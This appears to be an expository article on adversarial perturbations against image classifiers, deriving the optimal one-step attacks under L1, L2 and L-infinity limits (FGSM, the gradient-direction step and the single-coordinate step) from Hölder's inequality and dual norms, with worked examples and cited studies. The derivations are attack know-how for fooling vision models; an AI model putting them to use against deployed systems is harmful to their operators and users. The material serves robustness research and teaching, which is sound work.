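# Optimal first-order adversarial perturbations under L1, L2 and L-infinity limits, and the dual norms behind them

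## Small input changes, norms and the linearised loss

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker adds faint noise to a photograph so that an image classifier labels it as a different object, though people still see the same one. Finding the most damaging noise for a neural network is hard, so a widely used shortcut is to treat the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong its answer is) as linear, which is roughly true close to any one image. The small input change that most increases a linear function has an exact formula, which depends on how "small" is measured. Most of the literature uses the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, and each leads to a different perturbation.

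### Images, losses and input gradients

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, every image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so it is a vector x with d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. The stored values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. This is why limits on perturbations often appear as fractions such as 8/255.

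A classifier maps x to one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every class, converts the scores to probabilities and picks the most probable class. The loss L(x, y) compares those probabilities with the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for 1%. The predicted label changes abruptly from one class to another, but the loss changes continuously with x, so an attacker can look for small changes to x that increase it.

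An attack changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it. The attacker needs the input gradient g, whose coordinate gᵢ is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to xᵢ. If gᵢ is positive, slightly brightening coordinate i raises the loss; if gᵢ is negative, slightly darkening it does. The larger the magnitude of gᵢ, the faster the loss rises.

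Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, also computes all d derivatives in g with one backward pass. A forward pass first computes the loss and keeps the intermediate results. The backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back to the input. Estimating g by changing one coordinate slightly at a time would instead take more than 3,000 runs of the network for a single CIFAR-10 image.

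It also requires the network's weights, so optimal first-order perturbations belong to the white-box setting, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason for studying such a strong assumption is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, instead use "open-box" for attacks that use the gradient and "closed-box" for those that use only the model's outputs.

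### The attacker's problem and why it is hard

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the model receives x + δ in place of x. The attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and ε is the budget. The set of all perturbations within budget is the norm ball of radius ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example, so a claim that a model is robust means little without both.

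In a targeted attack, a variant of this problem, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the right one. In another variant, the minimum-norm attack, the attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the label, with no limit on its norm fixed in advance. For images, every coordinate of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, which is called the box constraint. The basic formulas ignore this constraint, which matters particularly for L1 attacks.

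Because a neural network's loss is not a concave function of its input, it can have many separate peaks inside the norm ball, and a method that climbs from x may stop at a low one. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a norm ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete for classifiers built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, so a method that could always find an input that flips the network's output could also find an assignment that makes the formula true. No known algorithm does that in polynomial time for every formula. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a similar hardness result for maximising the loss when each coordinate may vary within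 its own interval, which covers the L-infinity problem.

These theorems describe the worst case, using networks constructed for the proofs, so they rule out a guarantee but still allow good approximations. Marro and Lombardi tested small networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. They compared the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example with the smallest distance found by seven heuristic attacks, which was only 2% to 5% too large on average.

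### Replacing the loss by a linear function

The simplest approximation replaces the loss by its first-order Taylor expansion around x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. The first term is the loss on the unchanged image, which the attacker cannot affect. Only g·δ, the linear gain, depends on the perturbation, so the problem becomes

maximise g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

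This problem is far easier because the whole network, whatever its depth, enters only through the d numbers in g. There are no local maxima where a search can get stuck, and the attacker should always use the full budget, because doubling any helpful δ doubles its gain. However, the approximation error grows with δ, and its size at the budgets people use can only be found by measurement.

### Three norms and the shapes of their balls

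The three norms differ in how they combine the coordinates of δ into one number.

| Norm | Definition | Ball in two dimensions | Ball in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | \|δ₁\| + \|δ₂\| + … + \|δ_d\| | diamond | octahedron |
| L2 | √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²) | disc | ordinary ball |
| L-infinity | the largest of \|δ₁\|, …, \|δ_d\| | square | cube |

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms all belong to the Lp family, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p) for p at least 1, with L-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity. Papers on sparse attacks also use an "L0 norm", the number of coordinates that change. It is not a true norm, because doubling a nonzero δ does not double it.

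In the plane, the diamond has corners on the axes, at (±ε, 0) and (0, ±ε). The square has corners on the diagonals, at (±ε, ±ε), and the disc has none. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and the three shapes touch only where they meet the axes. In three dimensions, the octahedron has six corners, all on the axes, and the cube has eight, where every coordinate is ±ε. The position of the corners determines what the best perturbation looks like, because a linear function on a flat-sided shape always reaches its maximum at a corner (sometimes along a whole edge or face as well).

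For an image, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 means that every colour value may move by up to eight of its 255 steps. The attacker can change all 3,072 coordinates of a 32×32 colour image at once, because changing one does not reduce how far the others may move. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) motivated the L-infinity limit by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react if every coordinate changes by less than that. This argument is weaker for the limits in common use, which are several times larger.

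Under an L2 limit, changing one coordinate more leaves less room to change the others, and large changes use up that room disproportionately because the norm squares them. Changing one coordinate by 0.2 gives the same L2 norm as changing four coordinates by 0.1 each. It gives the same L1 norm as changing only two coordinates by 0.1 each, so an L1 limit does not penalise concentration. An L1 limit of 1 lets the attacker take one colour channel of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or spread the same total change thinly over the whole image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, point out that an L1 limit fixes how much an attacker may change but not where.

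The same numerical limit therefore allows very different perturbations under different norms. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical adversarial examples and chose by majority vote the noise levels they considered imperceptible. For attacks that used only one of these norms, they chose budgets of 16/255 under L-infinity, 2 under L2 and 20 under L1.

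### From a costly search to a formula

Researchers knew by 2004 that linear spam filters were easy to fool, according to NIST's history of the subject. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the same weakness in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while every pixel stayed in its valid range. They could not solve this exactly, so they moved the label condition into the objective and used box-constrained L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. An outer search adjusted the weight. The procedure gave an approximate solution for neural networks, though it would have found the true minimum if the loss had been convex.

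It was good enough to find an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Their MNIST experiments also showed that the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, but the model still classified about half of the digits correctly when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based attack in the same year.

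Each adversarial example needed its own constrained optimisation, with many gradient computations, so generating fresh examples throughout training was impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this search by linearising the loss, imposing an L-infinity limit and computing the best perturbation from a single input gradient. (They describe linearising around the parameters θ, but the gradient in their formula is with respect to the input x.) They suspected that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, since designers choose components such as ReLU units partly because near-linear models are easier to train. If so, an attack on the linearised loss should also work against the real network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this one step caused an error rate of 99.9% in a simple linear classifier and 89.4% in a neural network. That limit is large, at a quarter of the pixel range,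 though people can still read the digits.

### Current use and the dispute over perception

Researchers still normally evaluate robustness under norm limits. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the main metric as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under perturbations within a given norm and budget. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, estimates it with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet model with 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Scionis and colleagues object to relying on a single budget, because the ranking of models can change with the budget. When they varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet,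 all ten models they ranked moved by at least two places.

A more basic complaint is that none of these norms measures what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a very slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a viewer, although the Lp distance between the two versions can be large. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to increase a perturbation until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of 42 participants. One comparison used two perturbations that changed 288 red values of a cat photograph by equal amounts, one at random positions and the other around the eyes. Every Lp norm gives these perturbations the same size, but the median threshold was 62 colour steps for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes. This result counts against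 all Lp norms as exact models of what people notice.

Robustness within a norm ball also does not make a model categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust ImageNet models on images designed to make other robust models disagree. The models matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3%.

So it is safest to read a norm limit as a precise rule for a test, with only a loose connection to visibility. Precision is also what makes the linearised problem solvable by hand, as a small example shows. Suppose an input has four coordinates, its input gradient is

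g = (4, −2, 1, 0),

and the budget is ε = 0.1. Raising the first coordinate increases the loss four times as fast as raising the third. Raising the second lowers the loss, and the fourth has no first-order effect. An attacker who ignored the gradient and added 0.1 to every coordinate would get a linear gain of 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. This δ has an L-infinity norm of 0.1, which is within budget, but its L2 norm is 0.2 and its L1 norm is 0.4, so the other two limits forbid it. The perturbation (0.05, 0.05, 0, 0) satisfies all three limits and gains only 0.1. Both choices waste part of the budget by pushing the second coordinate the wrong way, and under each of the three limits the attacker can do better.

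## Hölder's inequality, dual norms and the largest linear gain

The most that an attacker can gain under a norm limit is the budget ε times a single number, the dual norm of the input gradient. For whichever norm ‖·‖ limits the perturbation, the dual norm of g is

‖g‖_dual = the largest value of g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

This is the largest linear gain with a budget of 1. For any other budget, every perturbation of norm at most ε is ε times a vector u of norm at most 1, and g·(εu) = ε(g·u). Hence

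largest linear gain = ε‖g‖_dual.

In a targeted attack, g is the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label. The attacker wants to lower this loss, so they reverse the sign of the δ that would increase it most. Since −δ has the same norm as δ, the largest possible first-order decrease is also ε‖g‖_dual.

The dual norm of the gradient measures how steep the loss is at x, relative to the norm that limits the perturbation. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) considers a point that moves continuously to lower a function as fast as possible, while a norm limits its speed to 1. The function then falls at a rate equal to the dual norm of its gradient.

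For a smooth loss, the linear approximation has an error of order ε², so halving a small ε roughly halves the gain and quarters the error. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) uses this to show that the best linear steps under L2 and L-infinity limits reach a loss within order ε² of the highest in the ball.

The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where p and q are conjugate exponents, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. This formula lets us compute the dual norm without considering every point of the ball, as the definition requires. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other (1/∞ counts as zero), L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L3 is L1.5. The proof uses Hölder's inequality to show that no allowed perturbation gains more than ε‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the Lq norm of g, and then constructs a perturbation that gains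 exactly that much.

### Proving Hölder's inequality

For any two vectors g and δ and any conjugate exponents p and q, Hölder's inequality is

|g₁δ₁| + |g₂δ₂| + … + |g_dδ_d| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

Leonard James Rogers found a slightly different form of Hölder's inequality in 1888, and Otto Hölder gave another proof in 1889. The linear gain g·δ is at most the sum on the left of the inequality, so the right-hand side limits the gain too.

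The two extreme cases have one-line proofs. If p = ∞, every |δᵢ| is at most ‖δ‖_∞, so the sum is at most ‖δ‖_∞ times |g₁| + … + |g_d|, which is ‖g‖₁‖δ‖_∞. If p = 1, every |gᵢ| is at most ‖g‖_∞, so the sum is at most ‖g‖_∞‖δ‖₁.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof starts from Young's inequality, which concerns two numbers a and b that are zero or positive:

ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q.

If a or b is zero, the left side is zero and the inequality clearly holds. Otherwise, write a = e^(s/p) and b = e^(t/q) for suitable numbers s and t, so that a^p = e^s, b^q = e^t and

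ab = e^(s/p + t/q).

The exponent s/p + t/q is a weighted average of s and t, because the weights 1/p and 1/q add up to 1. The exponential curve bends upwards, so its height at an average of two points is at most the same average of its heights at those points. This gives

e^(s/p + t/q) ≤ e^s/p + e^t/q = a^p/p + b^q/q,

which is Young's inequality. The curve has no straight stretch, so the two sides are equal only if s = t, that is, only if a^p = b^q. For p = q = 2, the inequality becomes 2ab ≤ a² + b², or (a − b)² ≥ 0.

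To get from two numbers to two vectors, first divide each vector by its norm. (If either vector is zero, both sides of Hölder's inequality are zero and there is nothing to prove.) Let

aᵢ = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖_p and bᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖_q.

After this scaling, the numbers aᵢ^p add up to 1, and so do the numbers bᵢ^q. Applying Young's inequality to each coordinate and adding the results gives

a₁b₁ + … + a_db_d ≤ (a₁^p + … + a_d^p)/p + (b₁^q + … + b_d^q)/q = 1/p + 1/q = 1.

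Multiplying both sides by ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p turns this into Hölder's inequality. The case p = q = 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

### The perturbation that reaches the bound

An upper bound is of use to an attacker only if some perturbation reaches it. The conditions for that come from looking at where the proof could lose something. For the gain to equal ε‖g‖_q, two things must hold:

- No δᵢ may have the opposite sign to gᵢ, since otherwise g·δ is smaller than the sum of the |gᵢδᵢ|.
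- Young's inequality must be an equality in every coordinate, so aᵢ^p = bᵢ^q for every i.

With the full budget in use, ‖δ‖_p = ε, and the second condition becomes |δᵢ|^p/ε^p = |gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^q. Taking the p-th root leaves the exponent q/p on the right. Multiplying 1/p + 1/q = 1 by q shows that q/p = q − 1. Together with the sign condition, this gives the general formula for p strictly between 1 and ∞:

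δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1),

where sign(gᵢ) is 1, −1 or 0.

Because (q − 1)p = q, raising |δᵢ| to the power p and adding over the coordinates gives ε^p(|g₁|^q + … + |g_d|^q)/‖g‖_q^q = ε^p, so δ has norm ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ equals ε|gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^(q−1), and these add up to ε‖g‖_q^q/‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q, so δ attains the bound. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) give this derivation in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* and note that an earlier paper stated the formula without deriving it.

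The formula also works for p = ∞, where q − 1 = 0 and only the signs of g remain. For p = 1 the exponent is infinite, but the attacker can still reach the bound by putting the whole budget into a coordinate where |gᵢ| is largest. So the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm for every p from 1 to ∞.

The exponent q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1), controls how unevenly the optimal perturbation treats the coordinates. In the example with g = (4, −2, 1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the first coordinate of the gradient is twice as large as the second. For p = 3 the exponent is 1/2, so the first coordinate of the perturbation is only √2 times as large as the second:

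δ ≈ (0.088, −0.062, 0.044, 0), with a gain of about 0.519.

For p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and the first coordinate is four times as large as the second:

δ ≈ (0.092, −0.023, 0.006, 0), with a gain of about 0.418.

Small values of p therefore concentrate the change where the gradient is largest, and large values spread it out.

Researchers use such intermediate norms. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that APGD, a widely used multi-step attack, and its L1 version work only for specific norms. The paper instead uses a closed-form step that works for every p ≥ 1 and keeps pixels between 0 and 1.

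The bound is also useful outside neural networks. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies it to a method that summarises data with a few directions. An attacker changes the data to increase the error of the summary, and the change affects that error only through its dot product with one vector β. By Hölder's inequality, this dot product lies between −ε‖β‖_q and ε‖β‖_q. The attacker can reach both ends of this range, so the search over whole vectors becomes a search over one number, and the worst case lies at one of the ends.

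If δ maximises a curved loss over the ball, and the gradient at x + δ is not zero, then δ satisfies the general formula with the gradient taken at x + δ. Otherwise, another allowed perturbation would have a larger dot product with this gradient, and a small move from δ towards it would raise the loss further. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on fast adversarial training, derives this condition with Lagrange multipliers. The condition is a fixed-point equation for δ, with δ also appearing in the gradient on the right. Setting δ = 0 on the right gives the ordinary one-step perturbation. Lower local maxima on the surface of the ball can also satisfy the equation, so a solution is not necessarily the best perturbation.

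### A hyperplane that slides until it leaves the ball

Geometrically, all perturbations with the same linear gain c lie on the hyperplane g·δ = c (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which is perpendicular to g. As c increases from zero, the hyperplane moves in the direction of g. It cuts through the ball until c reaches ε‖g‖_dual, where it touches the ball for the last time. The points of contact are the linear maximisers.

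In the plane, the last point of contact lies in the direction of g for every g only if the ball is a disc. For example, if the ball is a square and g = (4, 1), the line moves mostly to the right but leaves the square at the upper right corner, where both coordinates equal ε.

If p lies strictly between 1 and ∞ and g is not zero, exactly one point in the ball attains the maximum gain. Suppose two different points, δ and δ′, attained it, each with norm ε. Their midpoint would have the same gain. But |t|^p is strictly convex, so the p-th powers of the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates would add up to less than ε^p. The midpoint would then lie strictly inside the ball, and scaling it up to the surface would raise the gain above the maximum, a contradiction.

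The argument fails for p = 1 and p = ∞ because those balls have flat sides, and the midpoint of two points on one side stays on that side. A whole edge or face can then be optimal. Under an L1 limit, this happens if two or more coordinates of g tie for the largest magnitude: the attacker can divide the budget among them in any proportion. Under an L-infinity limit, it happens if some gᵢ is zero, because δᵢ can then take any value from −ε to ε without affecting the linear gain. The running example has such a coordinate, the fourth. (If g itself is zero, every point in the ball is optimal under every norm, with a gain of zero.)

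Ties matter in practice because an algorithm has to return a single perturbation. As *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* explains, any rule for choosing one must jump where the optimal face changes. For example, the L1 maximiser puts the whole budget into the first coordinate for g = (4, 3.99) and into the second for g = (3.99, 4), although the largest gain is 4ε in both cases. A tiny change in the gradient can therefore change the optimal perturbation completely while hardly affecting the gain. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the optimal perturbation changes continuously with g for nonzero g.

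### Any norm: the subgradients of the dual norm

A version of the formula holds for every norm, including those outside the Lp family. It uses subgradients, which extend the idea of a gradient to convex functions with kinks. A vector v is a subgradient of a convex function F at g if

F(h) ≥ F(g) + v·(h − g) for every h.

In other words, the flat surface with slope v that meets the graph of F at g never rises above the graph. Where F is smooth, its gradient is the only subgradient. At a kink there are many. For example, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of F(t) = |t| at t = 0.

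The general result is that the linear maximisers are exactly the vectors εv, where v is a subgradient of the dual norm at g. The proof is short in both directions. First, let v have norm at most 1 and reach the maximum, so that g·v = ‖g‖_dual. For every h, the definition of the dual norm gives

‖h‖_dual ≥ h·v = g·v + v·(h − g) = ‖g‖_dual + v·(h − g),

so v is a subgradient. Conversely, let v be a subgradient. Setting h = 0 gives g·v ≥ ‖g‖_dual, and setting h = 2g gives g·v ≤ ‖g‖_dual, so the two are equal. The subgradient inequality then reduces to h·v ≤ ‖h‖_dual for every h. Because the dual of the dual norm is the original norm, v has norm at most 1 and is therefore a maximiser.

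For the Lp norms, this leads back to the general formula. The derivative of ‖g‖_q with respect to gᵢ is sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1)/‖g‖_q^(q−1), as Roth and colleagues also derive, and multiplying it by ε gives δᵢ. Each coordinate of the best perturbation is therefore the rate at which the largest gain would grow if that coordinate of the gradient grew. An attacker has more than one best perturbation when the dual norm has a kink at g. For the L-infinity attacker, the dual norm is L1, which has kinks where a coordinate is zero. For the L1 attacker, the dual norm is L-infinity, which has kinks where coordinates tie for the largest magnitude.

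A weighted norm shows what the general version adds. People notice equal pixel changes sooner in some places than in others, as Sen and colleagues found with the cat's eyes, so an attacker might prefer to limit

√(b₁δ₁² + b₂δ₂² + … + b_dδ_d²),

with larger weights bᵢ where changes are easier to see. *Manifold constrained steepest descent for smooth and closed-set optimization* (2026) gives the dual for a wider class of such norms, in which a matrix takes the place of the weights. In the weighted case, the dual norm is √(g₁²/b₁ + … + g_d²/b_d), and the best perturbation is δᵢ = ε(gᵢ/bᵢ)/‖g‖_dual. If the first coordinate of the running example has weight 4 and the others have weight 1, the dual norm is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. With ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is about (0.033, −0.067, 0.033, 0), for a gain of 0.3. The first coordinate still has the largest gradient, but it no longer gets the largest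 change.

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) uses the subgradient version for linear regression, where the loss is the squared error of a prediction w·x. A perturbation δ shifts the error by w·δ. The worst perturbation is ε times a normalised subgradient of the dual norm at w, with the sign that pushes the error further from zero. If the error is already zero, either sign is equally bad.

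Some training algorithms use the same formula to choose each change to a network's weights. Optimisation papers call the routine that finds the best step a linear minimisation oracle, and its output is the attacker's best perturbation with the sign reversed. *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025) states the same link with subgradients of the dual norm for Muon, a training algorithm that uses a norm on whole weight matrices to limit the size of each step.

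### From the largest gain to the smallest perturbation

So far the budget was fixed and the gain was the unknown. Minimum-norm attacks reverse the question: how small can a perturbation be if it must achieve a linear gain of c? Hölder's inequality gives c = g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p, so

‖δ‖_p ≥ c/‖g‖_q.

The linear maximiser with budget ε = c/‖g‖_q gains exactly c, so it attains this lower limit. For g = (4, −2, 1, 0) and a gain of 0.7, the smallest sizes are as follows.

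| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm | Dual norm of g | Smallest size for a gain of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity | 4 | 0.175 |
| L1.5 | L3 | 4.179 | 0.167 |
| L2 | L2 | 4.583 | 0.153 |
| L3 | L1.5 | 5.191 | 0.135 |
| L-infinity | L1 | 7 | 0.1 |

Each row measures size differently, so the last column does not rank the norms by how visible their perturbations are. For example, a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 that gains 0.7 must change each of the first three coordinates by 0.1, so its L1 norm is at least 0.3.

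The distance from a point to a hyperplane follows directly. Let the hyperplane consist of all points z with w·z + b = 0. To move x onto it, a perturbation must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b), so the shortest one has the length

distance in the Lp norm = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

For p = 2 this is the formula from school geometry. The general version is older than research on adversarial images. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for the nearest point on a plane, under any norm, to separate two sets of points. It aimed to minimise the total distance from the misclassified points to the plane, whereas earlier methods minimised substitutes for that distance.

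In a two-class linear classifier, the hyperplane is the decision boundary, so the formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that brings an input to it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, state the equivalent result for a fixed budget ε. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a score w·x, the product y(w·x) is positive if the classification is correct, and an attacker can reduce it by at most ε‖w‖_q. Most common losses for such classifiers never rise as this product grows, so the perturbation that reduces it most also maximises the true loss, without approximation, for any ε.

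For a neural network, the decision boundary is curved and the formula gives only an estimate. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, apply it to the margin m, the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score, which falls to zero at the boundary. After linearising m, they show that no perturbation within budget can change the label if ε‖∇m‖_q is less than m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin at x. They therefore propose the average of m/‖∇m‖_q over a test set as a measure of robustness. Attacks that look for the nearest boundary use the matching perturbation as a single step and then repeat it. (The formula that Balda and colleagues print for this perturbation has ‖∇m‖_q to the power q − 1 in the denominator. The power should be q, since otherwise the linearised margin falls by m‖∇m‖_q instead of by m.)

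The ratio m/‖∇m‖_q does not guarantee that a network is safe from smaller perturbations, because the gradient may be much steeper a short distance from x. A guarantee needs a limit on the dual norm of the loss gradient throughout the ball. If that limit is K, the true loss cannot rise by more than Kε. Finlay and colleagues prove this bound, but a useful K is hard to find for a deep network. One standard method limits how fast the network's outputs can change by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices. For the networks in Finlay and colleagues' experiments, this product was at least 10¹², while the steepest output gradient they measured on test images had a norm of about 14.

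## The three optimal perturbations: signs, gradient direction and one coordinate

A few lines of algebra give the best perturbation under an L-infinity, L2 or L1 limit, without the general form of Hölder's inequality. Each derivation depends on how much changing one coordinate restricts changes to the others. In the running example, with g = (4, −2, 1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is different under each limit.

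### L-infinity: every coordinate moves by ε

An L-infinity limit requires −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for each coordinate separately. The linear gain g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is a sum in which each term contains only one coordinate of δ, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|, which gives

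δ = ε sign(g), with a gain of ε‖g‖₁.

In the example, δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) and the gain is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Adding 0.1 to every coordinate gained only 0.3.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this perturbation as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives it slightly differently. He first solves the problem for a two-class linear classifier with Hölder's inequality, then linearises a network's loss and applies the same solution.

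The formula uses only the signs of the gradient, so an attacker with a poor estimate of g may still find the best perturbation. A wrong sign in coordinate i reduces the gain by 2ε|gᵢ|, so it matters little where the gradient is small. In the example, a wrong sign in the third coordinate reduces the gain from 0.7 to 0.5, and a wrong sign in the first reduces it to −0.1.

### L2: the perturbation points along the gradient

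Under an L2 limit the coordinates share one budget. Split δ into a part along the gradient and a part r perpendicular to it:

δ = a g/‖g‖₂ + r, where g·r = 0.

The perpendicular part adds nothing to the gain, which is a‖g‖₂. By Pythagoras's theorem, a² + ‖r‖₂² ≤ ε², so any nonzero r leaves less room for a. The best choice is r = 0 and a = ε:

δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

Here ‖g‖₂ = √21 ≈ 4.583, so δ ≈ (0.087, −0.044, 0.022, 0) and the gain is about 0.458. Each coordinate contributes in proportion to gᵢ², so the first supplies 76% of the gain, the second 19% and the third 5%.

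Under an L2 limit, the attacker gains more by changing the weaker coordinates too. The L2 norm squares each change, so a small change to an untouched coordinate uses very little of the budget. Suppose the attacker starts from (0.1, 0, 0, 0), which gains 0.4. Reducing the first coordinate to 0.098 lowers the gain by 0.008 but makes room for a change of about −0.02 in the second, which adds 0.04.

Names for this perturbation vary. Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, calls the L2 step the "fast gradient method" (FGM) and the L-infinity step FGSM. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), two similar libraries, use "fast gradient method" for the whole family.

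### L1: one coordinate takes the whole budget

Under an L1 limit, a change to coordinate i adds |gᵢ| to the gain per unit of budget, however large the change already is. Moving budget from a coordinate with a smaller |gᵢ| to one with a larger |gᵢ| therefore always increases the gain. In the example, moving 0.01 from the second coordinate to the first loses 0.02 and gains 0.04. So the attacker does best by putting the whole budget on a coordinate k where |g_k| is largest. This gives δ_k = ε sign(g_k) with zeros elsewhere, for a gain of ε‖g‖_∞. In the example, δ = (0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the gain is 0.4.

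For an image, the optimal L1 perturbation changes one colour channel of one pixel, which can move by at most 1 before it leaves the valid range. The election security experts chose a budget of 20, far more than a change to one coordinate can use up. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that established L1 attacks are suboptimal because they do not account for this range.

| Limit on δ | Best perturbation | Largest gain | δ in the example | Gain in the example |
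|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.7 |
| L2 | εg/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022, 0) | 0.458 |
| L1 | ε sign(g_k) in coordinate k, 0 elsewhere | ε‖g‖_∞ | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

These solutions assume a fixed limit on the size of δ. Some attacks instead subtract a penalty for size, maximising g·δ − c‖δ‖ for some positive constant c. This does not work well with a linear loss, because doubling δ doubles both terms. If ‖g‖_dual is at most c, no perturbation does better than δ = 0, and if it is larger, the objective grows without limit. Chan shows this for the L1 norm, but the same argument covers every norm. A squared penalty does give a finite solution. Maximising g·δ − (c/2)‖δ‖₂² gives δ = g/c, which has the same direction as the L2 solution but is longer where the loss is steeper.

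### From the general formula to the two extremes

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the general formula makes the ratio between two coordinates of the best perturbation equal to

|δᵢ|/|δⱼ| = (|gᵢ|/|gⱼ|)^(q−1), where q − 1 = 1/(p − 1).

At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the exponent falls towards zero and the ratio between the magnitudes of any two coordinates with nonzero gradients approaches 1. At p = 100, the first coordinate of δ in the example is only 1.4% larger than the third, although its gradient is four times as large. The nonzero coordinates all approach ε in magnitude, which gives the sign solution.

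As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit. At p = 1.1 it is 10, so the first coordinate of δ is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large as the second and uses almost the whole budget. In the limit, every coordinate of δ whose gradient is smaller in magnitude than the largest drops to zero.

When several solutions are equally good, the limits also select one of them. A coordinate with zero gradient gets no change for any finite p above 1, so it stays at zero as p goes to infinity. Coordinates that tie for the largest absolute gradient get changes of equal size for every such p, so they split the whole budget equally in the limit as p goes to 1.

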